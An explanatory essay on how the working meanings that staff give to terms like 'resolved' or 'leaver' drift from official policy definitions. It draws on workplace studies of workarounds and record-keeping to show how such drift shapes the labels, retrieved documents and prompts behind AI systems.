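# Working meanings and official definitions in the data behind AI systems

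## Official definitions, working meanings and the three sources a model can learn from

Organisations define their terms in policies, manuals and data dictionaries (lists of a database's fields with the intended content of each), but staff may apply those terms differently. Colleagues usually cope because they know the local habits, but an AI system starts without that background. A system built from a company's policies picks up the written meanings, while one built from past database entries picks up whatever staff entered.

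Suppose a software company's customers report faults by opening tickets, which support staff update until the matter is finished. Under the company's support policy, a ticket is "resolved" when the customer confirms that the fix worked. Many customers never reply, so the support team sends a fix, waits three days, and sets the status to "Resolved" if it has heard nothing. Everyone on the team does this, and new colleagues learn to do it in their first week, but nobody has changed the policy.

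Real help desks disagree just as much about what "resolved" means. In *Resolve and close an incident*, a help page for ServiceNow's commercial ticketing product, an incident is resolved when service is restored. A satisfied user can then close it, or the software closes it after a set time. In *Service Commitment Goals*, Grand Valley State University uses "Resolved" once the technician has given the customer the resolution, and "Closed" once the customer confirms they are satisfied. Under Purdue's *Tickets with 'No Response'*, staff choose "Resolved", with the code "Inactivity", after one business day of silence, but the suggested message tells the customer that the ticket is becoming "Inactive". Under UNC Asheville's *Working with the IT Service Desk*, staff may close a ticket after three business days without a reply.

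Purdue's rule about silence is written down, so it is part of the official definition of "Resolved" there, while almost the same habit at the invented company contradicts company policy.

### The two meanings defined

An official definition is the meaning that a policy, manual, codebook or data dictionary gives a term. (A codebook lists categories for classifying cases, with instructions for applying them.) A working meaning is the one that a team's members actually apply when they use the term or fill in the data field.

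Anyone with access to the policy can look up the official definition of "resolved". The working meaning is harder to find because it depends on which tickets the team calls resolved, and a team member asked without warning may simply recite the policy. A working meaning is also shared by a group, so one person's private reading of "resolved" doesn't count as one unless colleagues share it.

The two meanings are easiest to compare case by case. Under both, a ticket is resolved if the customer confirms the fix and unresolved if the customer writes back that the fault persists. They differ only when the customer stays silent for three days. Two definitions that sound very different can still classify nearly every case the same way, and a small difference in wording can matter a great deal if the disputed case is common.

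Calling a meaning "official" or "working" doesn't imply that it is correct. Safety research has a similar pair of terms, "work-as-imagined" for how people think work should go and "work-as-done" for how it actually goes. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value these terms because they let people discuss the difference without insisting that one side is right.

### One ticket, several histories

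Suppose an auditor pulls a ticket marked "Resolved" from the company's system, and the file contains no message from the customer. This could have several quite different explanations, most of which do not involve a working meaning that contradicts the policy.

The worker may have meant to choose "Waiting for reply" and clicked the wrong line. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls an unintended action like this a slip and distinguishes it from a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule. The worker will correct her slip if she is shown the ticket, but a colleague who applies the three-day rule will leave the entry as it is. Slips also tend to be scattered across tickets, whereas the three-day rule produces the same entry on every ticket that gets no reply.

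HSE has another category, the mistake, for someone who does the wrong thing believing it to be right, and it warns that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. A recruit who learned "resolved" from colleagues and has never opened the policy fits this category. She is not defying anyone, yet she applies the team's working meaning as fully as the person who started the habit, perhaps as a workaround (a deliberate departure from a designed procedure to get past an obstacle). The nearest term to "working meaning" in the safety literature is "routine violation", which NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, defines in *Human factors* as a violation that most members of a workplace commit. But NOPSEMA describes a violation as a failure to apply a *good* rule, whereas "working meaning" applies whether or not the rule is good.

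A ticket's status contradicts the policy if a reader could tell from the document alone that the status is wrong. The confirmation rule makes that possible for the silent ticket. If the policy had asked only for "a satisfactory outcome", it would not have settled the case, and the team would have been filling a gap in the text. GVSU's definition has a similar gap, because a technician who has sent a fix that fails has arguably given "the resolution" and arguably has not.

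Checking a record against a policy from a different date can show a conflict that never existed. Suppose the company accepted three days' silence as grounds for resolving a ticket until June, then introduced the confirmation rule in July. A ticket that staff resolved on silence in March was correct, but an auditor who checks it against July's policy will see an error. If staff still resolve tickets on silence in August, they are contradicting the policy. UW–Madison's *Aging incidents process overview* similarly announced that, from September 2021, software would resolve tickets after two weeks without action, following a one-off clearance that notified neither customers nor staff. A count of the university's resolved tickets that spans that date therefore combines different kinds of event.

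Measurements can shift in the same way. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, mention a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while introducing a system to warn of deteriorating patients. The new values were on a different scale from the old ones.

Fraud is different from using a working meaning. A worker whose bonus depends on ticket counts might choose "Resolved" after the customer has written back to complain, and delete the complaint. Her colleagues would not call that ticket resolved either, so the entry is false under both the official and the working meaning. She also has to hide what she did, whereas the whole team knows about the three-day rule. HSE notes that violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done. The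 distinction is less clear higher up the company. A support manager may report the share of resolved tickets to directors who have read only the policy, knowing they will assume the official meaning. The figure then misleads them even though every entry behind it is honest under the team's working meaning.

Sometimes there is no single official definition for a working meaning to contradict. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) give an example from purchasing in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*. A standard operating procedure (SOP), a written sequence of steps for a routine task, lets staff accept invoices that deviate from the order by less than 250 euros, but one plant's policy sets a lower limit. When a deviation falls between the two limits, staff at that plant can't follow both texts.

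### Documents, records and practice

A model could in principle learn what "resolved" means from documents, records or practice. A document, such as the support policy, sets out what should happen or what a term should mean. A record is an entry that a person or program makes during work to report what someone did or found, such as the ticket's status or the time of its last change. Practice is what people actually do, whether or not a document prescribes it or a record shows it.

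Quality managers make nearly the same distinction between documents and records. ISO 9000:2015, the international standard for their vocabulary, separates information that an organisation creates in order to operate from evidence of the results it achieved, which it calls "records". The European Union's rail agency, ERA, reproduces this wording in *Documented information*. ISO also treats a record as one kind of document, as the definition in NIST's *Record* shows. That wider usage would blur the ticket case, where the confirmation rule is in the policy and the three-day rule is in the status field. Another note in the standard, which ERA also reproduces, gives revision control as an example of a requirement for specifications and retrievability as an example for records. The invented company's policy likewise has a version number, while its tickets don't show which version was in force when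 staff filled them in.

The difference between records and practice is easier to miss. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, explains work-as-done as "(descriptions of) how something is actually done", but does not mention that somebody has to produce the descriptions. Steven Shorrock, who writes about human factors, separates the description from the activity. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, argues that people who try to understand or change work hardly ever deal with the activity itself and rely on proxies. A proxy is a recorded quantity, or in Shorrock's broader use anything, that stands in for what one wants to know. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, uses "work-as-disclosed" for whatever people say or write about work. It tends to differ from the work itself because people may not know the work well, may struggle to describe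 it, or may fear the consequences of being frank.

At the invented company, a worker handling a silent ticket sends a fix on Monday. On Tuesday she rings the customer and gets voicemail. She asks a colleague whether the same fix worked elsewhere, hears that it did, and on Thursday sets the status. The database stores the status, a code and a time, and perhaps the text of Monday's email, but nothing about the phone call or the chat with the colleague. When a developer claims to have trained a model on "how our people really work", the training data is almost always of this kind, and a model can learn only from what has been captured as data.

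The loss matters more because records can also misrepresent practice in ways that the data alone will not reveal. If a customer confirms by phone and the worker never notes it, the record suggests that the worker broke the policy when they followed it. If the form will not save until someone ticks "customer confirmed", a worker may tick it when the customer has not replied, making it look as if the policy was followed. In UW–Madison's software, a ticket can also be resolved without anyone doing anything. Comparing the policy with the database cannot distinguish these cases, even with a million more tickets recorded through the same form.

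Some of what staff know may never appear on a form. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, uses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to argue that much of what makes a company's developers effective lies in practice and judgement rather than in any document a system could retrieve.

Recording work in more detail narrows this gap. In April 2026 Meta announced software that would log its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. Agents are language models that can act through tools, such as a ticketing system, as well as answer questions. Meta said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. By June, after a petition with more than 1,500 signatures, the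 company was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

Such a log is much closer to actual practice than a status field is. At the invented company, it would capture the hesitation on Thursday and the click on "Resolved". But it would still be only a record, without the phone call or the worker's reasons, and if staff could pause it, they would choose where the gaps fell.

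### How a source reaches a model

Developers can use documents and records to shape a model's behaviour by training it on labels, retrieving material while the system runs, or putting instructions in the prompt.

A label is the value that developers train a model to predict, or the value they grade its predictions against. In the simplest case, it is one column of a table, and the other columns supply the input, such as the text of the ticket and the product concerned. During training, the model predicts the label for each past ticket, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The policy plays no part in this process, so the model gets better at predicting what staff entered. A language model that developers train further on old support conversations learns in much the same way, with the next word of the worker's actual reply as the label.

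Google's *Datasets*, a training page for developers, distinguishes a direct label, which is identical to what the model should predict, from a proxy label, which is only similar. If a company wants to find bicycle owners but has data only on who recently bought a bicycle, the purchase column is a fairly good proxy, though some buyers gave the bicycle away. That column's name makes it clear that it records purchases rather than ownership. A column called "resolved" looks like a direct label for a model that should predict customer confirmation, but under the three-day rule it is a proxy. Reinmund and colleagues describe a separate problem that can arise even when a label is accurately named. A child-welfare tool may predict the long-term risk of another referral when the case workers care about immediate danger.

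In retrieval, a search program selects passages that seem relevant to a question from a store of texts and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model's internal numbers don't change. The company can replace its policy overnight, and the next answer can draw on the new text, provided the search finds it. Kirchdorfer and colleagues caution that different agents may retrieve different fragments, miss rules that apply across topics, or rely on outdated sources.

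Records can arrive the same way. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists both querying databases and reading PDF files among an agent's tools. An agent at the invented company could therefore read the confirmation rule in the policy and count the "Resolved" rows in the ticket table, both accurately, and still be wrong when it told a director that this many customers had confirmed their fix.

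The prompt is the text a model receives as input, including any standing instructions from the developer. OpenAI advises builders to base those instructions on existing operating procedures, support scripts or policy documents. It also supplies a sample prompt for having a model turn a help-centre article into unambiguous numbered steps. If the company built its support agent this way, the agent's instructions would include the confirmation rule, but they would include the three-day rule only if somebody on the team had written it down. Where the article is vague, the model's rewrite has to adopt one meaning, and the support team may never see which.

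An AI agent with permission to update tickets also creates records. If it waits for confirmation before marking a ticket "resolved" while human staff keep closing tickets after three days, "resolved" will have two meanings in the status column, and the next model may train on both.

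## Why a written procedure does not fix what its terms mean

The software company could try to end the disagreement over "resolved" by adding to its policy that a customer "confirms" a fix only by replying in writing. Staff would then have to decide whether an out-of-office message counts as a reply, whether "thanks, I'll try it tonight" confirms anything, and whether the customer's assistant can answer for the customer. A manager could write a rule for each of these cases, but staff would still have to decide how the words in each new rule apply to tickets the manager hadn't foreseen.

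From the 1960s onwards, sociologists and anthropologists used ethnography, the close study of people where they live or work, to describe the same difficulty in offices and repair work. They argued that a rule cannot list all the conditions of its own use, so workers have to decide what it means in each case. Because supervisors and auditors may check the case later, workers also write the record to show that they followed the rule. If they are right, the written procedure does not contain the meaning that workers apply, and the record can hide it.

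The claim about rules is almost a matter of logic. The claims about workers need evidence, and they could be true in one office and false in another.

### Where the wording runs out

Heath and Luff (2009), in *Documents and professional practice*, open a chapter on medical records with a passage from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart argues that people who write general rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and have not fully decided what they want in situations they never pictured. Whoever wrote "the customer confirms" had not considered whether an out-of-office message counts.

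At a welfare office, a question of this kind could decide whether somebody received money. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*, describes the staff who handled new applications at an office he calls Lakeside, in the western United States. Applicants for old-age assistance could possess only a modest amount of personal property. One applicant shared a bank account with her daughter and said that half the money was the daughter's. She was under the limit only if her daughter's half was not counted. Staff would not rely on either woman's word. Unless bank records showed how much each had deposited, they applied the banking rule that either holder of a joint account may withdraw everything, and counted the whole balance as the applicant's.

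In that office, "possess" had come to mean roughly "have legal access to, unless papers show otherwise". This reading is sensible, but nobody could get it from the property limit alone, and another office might just as sensibly have split the balance in half.

Even a rule that looks mechanical can call for a decision. Lakeside's receptionists used a ring binder to assign applicants to caseworkers, with a row for each caseworker on duty and six columns for the day's interviews. They were supposed to fill the first column from top to bottom, then the next. Once, when taking the cases in order caused a problem, the receptionist suspended the rule and considered this a reasonable solution.

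Whether the receptionist broke the rule depends on who is judging. Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, quotes an earlier text in which Zimmerman treats what staff do as the "governing sense" of their rules. On this view, the receptionist's decision is evidence of what the assignment rule meant to the people who used it. Zimmerman left the question of whether staff had broken a rule to the people whose job is to decide it, and asked researchers not to substitute their own reading.

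Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star generalized this point in 1986, in a line that Schmidt quotes: "No representation of the world is either complete or permanent." They called the effort of fitting tasks together and coping with whatever the plan left out "articulation work". This effort produces a "local closure", a temporary settlement that lets the work continue. The receptionist's decision was a local closure because it dealt with that day's queue and left the written rule unchanged.

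A single settlement of this kind becomes a working meaning only when a group shares it. Julian Orr's study of Xerox photocopier technicians helps to explain how such knowledge spreads. The company gave them step-by-step guides for diagnosing and repairing the machines. Where the guides were inadequate, the technicians improvised, and they passed on what they had learned by telling each other stories about past repairs. Brown and Duguid (1991) built on this research in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, which distinguishes "canonical practice", the work as manuals and job descriptions present it, from "non-canonical practice", what technicians did outside those descriptions. They argue that conventional job descriptions mask both the work and the learning that goes on in such groups, so managers who rely on the descriptions to improve the work will miss both.

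These terms describe activities, whereas "official definition" and "working meaning" describe interpretations of a term. A technician can depart from the repair guide while understanding every word in it as intended. But the conversations that teach a newcomer how to fix a copier can also teach them when to call it fixed.

### A payment with a page missing

In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) follows one case from beginning to end. She worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and in 1979 studied an accounting office that paid suppliers for several sites of a large corporation. She taped the staff's conversations because people who describe their work afterwards tend to tidy it up. The office was a hard test for the argument because, by Suchman's account, the standards for a good accounting file are much more explicit than those for the records of a welfare office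 or psychiatric clinic.

A purchase that went smoothly had seven steps:

1. The purchasing department issues a purchase order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. As the goods arrive, the receiving department marks them off on its own copy, called the receiver, and sends a copy of that to accounting.
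4. The supplier's invoice arrives by post, and accounting matches it with the purchase order and the receiver.
5. With all three papers in hand, a clerk checks prices, quantities, sales tax, account numbers and part numbers.
6. If everything agrees, the office begins to prepare the payment.
7. After paying, the office attaches the three papers behind a copy of the cheque and moves them to the paid file.

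If the goods came in instalments, staff noted each payment in the margin of the purchase order and returned the order to the temporary file until the last bill.

An invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order was overdue. The purchase order was missing, along with any margin notes about earlier payments. The receiver showed that all eight items had arrived, but the paid file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8, so six items seemed to be unpaid. Yet the supplier said that paying the overdue invoice, which covered only two of those six, would complete the order.

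The clerk, K, and her supervisor, R, first agreed that there must be another payment on file for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and R began searching the supplier's whole folder. K remembered that someone at the supplier had called the overdue bill the third on this order. The invoices for item 3 and item 8 were the first two, so there might be no other bill to find.

Then K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only a second page. It listed three units at $156, with $117 of tax, which was too high for those units alone. (Even at $156 each, the rate would have been 25 per cent.) The missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5. That also explained why their packing slips were with this invoice, and it meant the office had already paid for them.

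R told K to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page one. Suchman writes that once the two had established the history of the overdue invoice, the office paid it by acting "as though the record were complete" and filled in the documentation afterwards where necessary.

Step 5 requires three papers in hand, and K and R had no purchase order and only part of an earlier invoice. Suchman nevertheless denies that workers like these "fake" the orderliness of their files. K and R wanted the company to pay what it owed, and they wanted the file to show a critical stranger why it had paid and that the process was orderly. They worked out what the company owed before it paid, and the page they asked for was real, whereas a fraudulent clerk would have added an invoice for goods that never came. In Suchman's view, a standard procedure specifies the result of the work,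 but not necessarily how to reach it. Staff therefore comply with the procedure by putting together an orderly file, so the file does not misrepresent some truer kind of compliance.

This defence works better for some readers of the file than for others. An auditor checking whether the company owed the money will get the right answer, but one checking whether the office ever pays on incomplete papers may get the wrong one, unless the replacement page is dated. A model trained on the finished files would have the second auditor's problem, because a purchase whose papers staff had reconstructed would look the same as one that went smoothly.

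Suchman also saw a consequence for software. If designers assume that office work consists of carrying out the listed steps, staff have to do the interpreting before they enter anything. The system then receives the result of K and R's investigation without their reasoning.

### Records written for a later reader

According to Zimmerman, receptionists at Lakeside recorded each visitor's name, business and time of arrival in a ledger, and later added when they assigned an applicant to a caseworker. They kept these records in case an applicant appealed, the state reviewed the office or a newspaper criticised it. Staff treated a ledger entry as a fact because they assumed that any receptionist following the routine would have written the same thing. A reader who shares that assumption has no reason to ask what the receptionist had to decide.

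Lakeside's statistics had a similar weakness. The office measured its work by the number of signed applications, and high figures helped it ask for more staff. Caseworkers could cancel applications for various reasons, but supervisors discouraged this because it would lower the count. Every application in the total was real, but anyone who used the total to estimate how many people still needed a decision would have counted some applications that caseworkers might otherwise have cancelled.

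In other cases the record omits what an outsider wants to know. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter from 1967, describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The researchers went through the files on 661 cases. They had to replace the coders they had planned to use with sociology graduates, whom they allowed to draw inferences, and they still could not answer many of their questions. They could not find the applicant's occupation in 55.6 per cent of cases or level of education in 60.7 per cent. The files nearly always identified the clinician who had conducted the intake interview, but in 44.6 per cent of cases the researchers could not tell whether the conference that decided on admission had been planned or improvised.

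Garfinkel calls such gaps "normal, natural troubles" because they arose from staff doing their work in ways the clinic considered correct. A receptionist can record a patient's sex at a glance, but recording a full employment history takes time. Staff also had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could specify, and many valued paperwork less than their clinical work. If managers insisted on the paperwork, staff were likely to find informal ways of reporting that protected their other duties and kept managers misinformed.

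Garfinkel argued that staff recorded what they might one day need to show that they had treated the patient properly. A file can serve that purpose without the patient's occupation. The records were therefore "bad" for research, but for good organisational reasons, and Garfinkel doubted that a bigger budget for record-keeping would be enough to change them.

The clinic's percentages measure missing information, which is visible, but not how many completed fields meant something different from what a researcher would assume.

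### When the procedure does direct the work

Schmidt, who studied how people use computers to work together, thought his field had concluded too much from these studies. In a later book, Suchman compared plans to maps, which travellers consult but which do not control where they go. Schmidt accepted that no procedure can describe an action completely, but he objected to the conclusion that procedures only help people orient themselves.

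He objects mainly that the accounting case was a breakdown. Two papers were missing, so K and R were working outside the conditions the seven steps were designed for. The episode provides almost no evidence about how K handles an order when all the papers match. Suchman called the study "suggestive rather than exhaustive", but she drew general conclusions about offices from it, and other researchers repeated them without her caution.

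Some of Schmidt's own evidence comes from a factory that coordinated cabinet production with *kanban*, Japanese for "card". Each container of parts had a card giving the part number and the quantity. When a worker further down the line had used the parts, the card went back to the worker who made them, as an order for another batch. Nobody could make a part without a card. Workers who received one made the batch without negotiating or looking for reasons not to, because they would have had no hope of working out for themselves which of many competing orders should come first. Schmidt calls this kind of procedure a script because it gives people their next step.

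The cards worked badly when demand changed sharply. If the factory used up a part that only a rare model needed, the returning card would trigger an order for more, even if nobody would need the part for months and urgent jobs were waiting for the same machines. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might therefore keep the card in a back pocket for a while. When managers learned of this, they were delighted, and the chief executive said the firm would have gone bust without these workers. Schmidt points out that the workers had adjusted the system for a time, not abandoned it, and the usual rules applied again as soon as the card was back in circulation.

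Someone who knew only the written rules could have predicted what these workers would do on an ordinary day, but not during a rush order. The cards would have shown at most that one of them was slow to come back during the rush. The factory is good evidence that workers don't reinterpret a rule every time they use it. It also supports the older argument about documents, because the rules left out the exception for rush orders, which every competent worker knew about.

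Schmidt thinks scale matters too. People who share a room can sort out many problems by talking, and may hardly need the written plan. At a Danish instrument maker, programmers who had worked alone or in pairs joined a project of eleven that produced about 200,000 lines of code. Meetings and shared offices were no longer enough, and they nearly gave up on their goals. They recovered by inventing procedures, including a bug report form that was passed from the person who found a fault to the programmer who had to fix it. Receiving the form meant the programmer had a job to do. Three designers still had to judge how severe each bug was, which a form cannot determine.

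Schmidt also objects, following the sociologist Egon Bittner, that a rule may look unrealistic only because the researcher reads it literally and ignores assumptions that everyone in the office takes for granted. He suspects this happened in a study of engineers who used a chart with firm start and end dates. The researcher thought the chart gave an illusion of precision, but offered no evidence that it had misled any of the engineers. If Bittner is right, experienced staff may see no conflict between the rule and their practice. The difficulty remains for anyone who reads the rule without knowing those assumptions, such as a new recruit or a software developer.

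### A checklist and a refund policy

An aircraft checklist is one of Schmidt's clearest examples of a script. The crew must complete every item once, in a set order, before a stage of the flight such as take-off or landing. The list is meant to leave less to individual judgement, so a map would be a poor comparison for it. Schmidt bases this argument on the list's purpose and does not report watching crews use one.

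A pilots' checklist specifies the order of its items more clearly than what counts as checking them. One pilot looks at the gauge when the item comes up, while another looked a minute ago and answers from memory. If both tick the box, their marks look the same. A crew could therefore follow the sequence perfectly and still have its own working meaning of "checked".

Refund policies leave more room for interpretation. Suppose a shop gives a full refund on unused goods returned within 30 days. When a customer brings back a sealed kettle on day ten with the receipt, the assistant refunds it without hesitation. When another brings one back on day 45, the assistant refuses. Schmidt's account fits both cases, and a new employee who had read the policy that morning would make the same decisions.

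A customer returns a kettle after a week because it leaked the first time she filled it. She has used it, but the shop assistant is sure that the shop did not mean to keep her money in a case like this. Someone else returns a coat after wearing it around the house for ten minutes. Over time the staff come to treat "unused" as "faulty, or good enough to sell again". The till has only two options, "unused" and "refuse refund", so they choose "unused" for the leaking kettle, the coat and the sealed box. In the sales data, all three returns look the same and appear to comply with the policy.

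Once the shop has decided whether to count from purchase or delivery, the 30-day limit gives staff fairly firm direction. "Unused" does so only in easy cases. A single sentence of the policy can contain both kinds of term, so it makes little sense to classify the whole policy as a map or a script. How much the looseness of "unused" matters depends on what share of returns are like the coat rather than the sealed box.

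### What a few cases can establish

None of these studies measured how often a working meaning departs from an official one. Suchman analysed one episode involving two people, and chose it because it illustrated her point clearly. Zimmerman closely observed 14 caseworkers, three supervisors and three clerks in an office of 263 people. Schmidt's factory is also a single case, so it cannot show how often procedures work as scripts.

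One well-documented case is still enough to refute a universal claim, and the case of K and R shows that an orderly file need not result from the prescribed steps. Their conversation also shows how the file became orderly without those steps being followed, which a statistical survey of files would probably have missed. But one episode cannot support Suchman's claim that completing records after the fact is "central" to record-keeping.

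The evidence is somewhat stronger because similar observations come from a welfare office, a clinic, an accounting department and a repair service, but they are not fully independent. Zimmerman took his approach from Garfinkel, and Suchman cites them both, so these researchers were inclined to look for the same thing.

Suppose the accounting office handles 10,000 purchases a year. The missing page is consistent with one such payment a year or with 3,000. If every paper carried the date it entered the file, an auditor could draw 300 files at random and look for papers that arrived after the payment. If the auditor found none, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all files contained such papers. Without the dates, the auditor would learn very little from 300 tidy files, because K and R set out to make the files tidy.

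## Workarounds and how they become local definitions

The accounting clerk and her supervisor dealt with their missing page once, and the next order with all its papers could go through as usual. Other obstacles come back every day, so staff settle on a workaround, repeat it and teach it to newcomers. Eventually a word or data field takes on a meaning its designers never gave it. The support team's three-day rule for silent customers may well have started this way.

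For *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) collected about 300 articles that mention workarounds and built a theory to cover them. He defines a workaround broadly, as a change to part of an existing "work system" that is meant to get past a perceived obstacle to a goal. A work system is the people, information, tools and procedures that together produce something for a customer. The obstacle may be a broken scanner, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or the worker's own.

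### From an obstacle to a habit

Alter sets out the theory as a sequence, which fits the support team quite well. Before anything goes wrong, the company has a procedure and a way of monitoring and rewarding staff, who have their own goals. Suppose the company counts each worker's open tickets. A customer stops replying, but the policy forbids the worker to mark the ticket "Resolved", so it will stay in her queue indefinitely. She now perceives a need for a workaround.

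Next she considers whether to phone again, leave the ticket open, ask for a new "No reply" status, or wait three days and choose "Resolved". Which options occur to her depends partly on how well she knows the software. In Alter's account, she then compares the costs, benefits and risks, including whether a manager would notice and whether it would be wrong, and either picks an option or drops the idea. Her choice has local consequences, such as a shorter queue, and broader ones if directors take "Resolved" to mean that customers confirmed their fixes.

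Alter's theory works better as a list of things to ask about than as a way of predicting what people will do. He revised his diagram until it fitted the examples, so the fit is unsurprising, as he concedes. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried, so the examples can't show what stops people from trying one.

The sequence also fits the first worker who closed a silent ticket better than it fits the recruits who learned the three-day rule from her, because they saw no obstacle and compared no options.

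### Errors, policies kept for show and gamed targets

Alter doesn't count accidents and mistakes as workarounds, because nobody makes them in pursuit of a goal. Decoupling is deliberate, but it involves the organisation more than the individual worker. An organisation adopts a policy to satisfy regulators, customers or the public, then lets the work go on without it. A workaround usually gets past a rule that managers meant staff to follow. Managers who decouple a policy from the work don't expect staff to follow it, though they may still want to be able to show it on request.

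Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *I know I shouldn't but …*. They observed and interviewed nurses on six wards in two Australian hospitals, apparently around 2010, judging by the study's ethics reference numbers. Some nurses said that policy reserved "the keys" for permanent staff, but that management would put a casual nurse in charge when it suited the hospital. One casual nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" after any incident because she had known the policy. If she was right, management would have blamed her under a policy it had set aside to fill the rota.

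Gaming starts with a measure that will be used to judge staff. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) defines it as "reactive subversion", such as hitting a target without serving its purpose. Alter counts gaming as a kind of workaround, but its usual aim is to reach the target number. Other workarounds are usually meant to get the work done, as when a nurse skips a scan in order to give a drug.

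At a children's service that Alter cites, social workers with production targets logged some cases as completed while holding them for further review. This let them meet the target and still do the review, but "completed" came to include cases that were still open.

Gaming can also happen without changing what any term means. Bevan and Hood recall that in 2005 a voter asked Tony Blair about a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients could no longer book more than 48 hours ahead. The appointment records could be accurate even though the target had made things worse for anyone who wanted to book a week in advance.

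### What a barcode log leaves out

In many hospitals, a nurse giving medication scans a barcode on the drug and another on the patient's wristband. A computer compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse can then correct the error, or override the alert and enter a reason. The system also uses the scan to fill in the dose in the patient's record.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff and managers, sat in on meetings, and took part in one hospital's review of how the process could fail. They also analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals. Each method alone would have missed some workarounds or their causes, since nurses may not mention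 a habit in an interview and an observer may not see the reason for it.

The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, nurses or doctors left out a step, for instance by giving a drug without scanning the patient. In one, they did steps in the wrong order, typically recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, nurses changed a step or added an unauthorised one. Some had stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes to doorjambs, carts and scanners, or wore several on a sleeve, and scanned those instead.

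The researchers also listed 31 probable causes. Some were staffing problems, such as poor training or too few people, but many were practical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels were torn, batteries died, carts were too big for the rooms, and the pharmacy sent tablets in the wrong strength.

In the month of logs, nurses recorded 307,698 doses and overrode alerts for 10.3 per cent of them. The system logs an override when a nurse records a dose without a confirming scan. If a nurse scanned a patient's barcode on a doorjamb, the log would show a correct identity check even though nobody had checked the patient's wrist, so the override rate isn't the rate of workarounds.

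The reasons nurses entered weren't much help either. For 24,620 medication overrides, more than three-quarters of the total, they reported a scanning failure without saying whether the label, the scanner or something else caused it.

The recorded dose can be wrong too. In one of the study's examples, a patient needs 4 milligrams of morphine, but the hospital has supplied a 10-milligram syringe. The nurse scans the syringe, gives 4 milligrams, and leaves the record at 10, because entering a partial dose takes extra steps. If only half the dose is available, a nurse may also scan the package twice to record a full one, give what there is, and reorder the rest.

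If every nurse on a ward recorded morphine this way, the dose column would contain the amount in a full syringe. The nurses would know that "10 mg" meant one syringe, partly used, but a doctor elsewhere might conclude that the patient had tolerated two and a half times the dose she received. Koppel and colleagues established that the habit existed but not how common it was, so their study can't show whether it was universal on any ward. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists the underlying obstacles of missing or unusable barcodes and a poor fit between the technology and clinical work.

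### How one person's fix becomes the team's meaning

Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen (2020), in *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations*, traced nine workarounds at a media company, an auditing firm and a public university, mainly through 23 interviews but also through documents and observation. The workarounds spread because colleagues told each other about them, or because someone noticed that another person's work didn't look as expected and found out why.

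The media company had new software for handling staff who joined, changed jobs or left. Its personnel department classed anyone who left a subsidiary as a "leaver", even if they were moving to another part of the same group, because legally they had left their employer. The IT department took "leaver" to mean someone who was leaving the group altogether, and permanently deleted their account. It often discovered much later that the person still worked for the group and needed a new account.

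An IT employee suggested deactivating leavers' accounts instead of deleting them, and the whole IT department adopted the idea. The employee told the researchers that he and his colleagues now knew to "be careful not to delete everything immediately" when a leaver notice arrived. At first, this changed only what IT did. Once everyone in the department treated the notice as a sign that somebody *might* have left the company, its working meaning had changed for them, even though the personnel department could go on entering "leaver" as before.

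At the university, workarounds spread much less. Secretaries planned courses in their own Excel files, the faculty office used SharePoint, and the room managers used a physical planning board. People could recognise a workaround only if they dealt directly with the person using it. Wolf and colleagues conclude that workarounds spread more easily where one person's entry prompts the next person's task. A comparison of three organisations that differ in many other ways can't prove this. If it is true, a working meaning would follow the path of a form through an organisation more closely than it follows the organisation chart.

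Managers can make a working meaning official. At the media company and the auditing firm, managers weighed the benefits and drawbacks of workarounds before officially adopting them. But managers can adopt only the workarounds they hear about, and at least one employee at the media company kept one quiet for fear of how superiors would see it.

A habit can be common without creating any shared meaning. Van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues (2019), in *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems*, interviewed and observed 12 team managers at a Dutch supermarket chain, then surveyed others on which of 29 workarounds they used. Of the 292 who replied, 163 said they picked a random category for a helpdesk question when none fitted. The habit had come up only twice in the interviews, which suggests that people will recognise something on a list that they wouldn't think to mention. The researchers recruited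 respondents through a Facebook group, so the proportion may differ across the whole chain.

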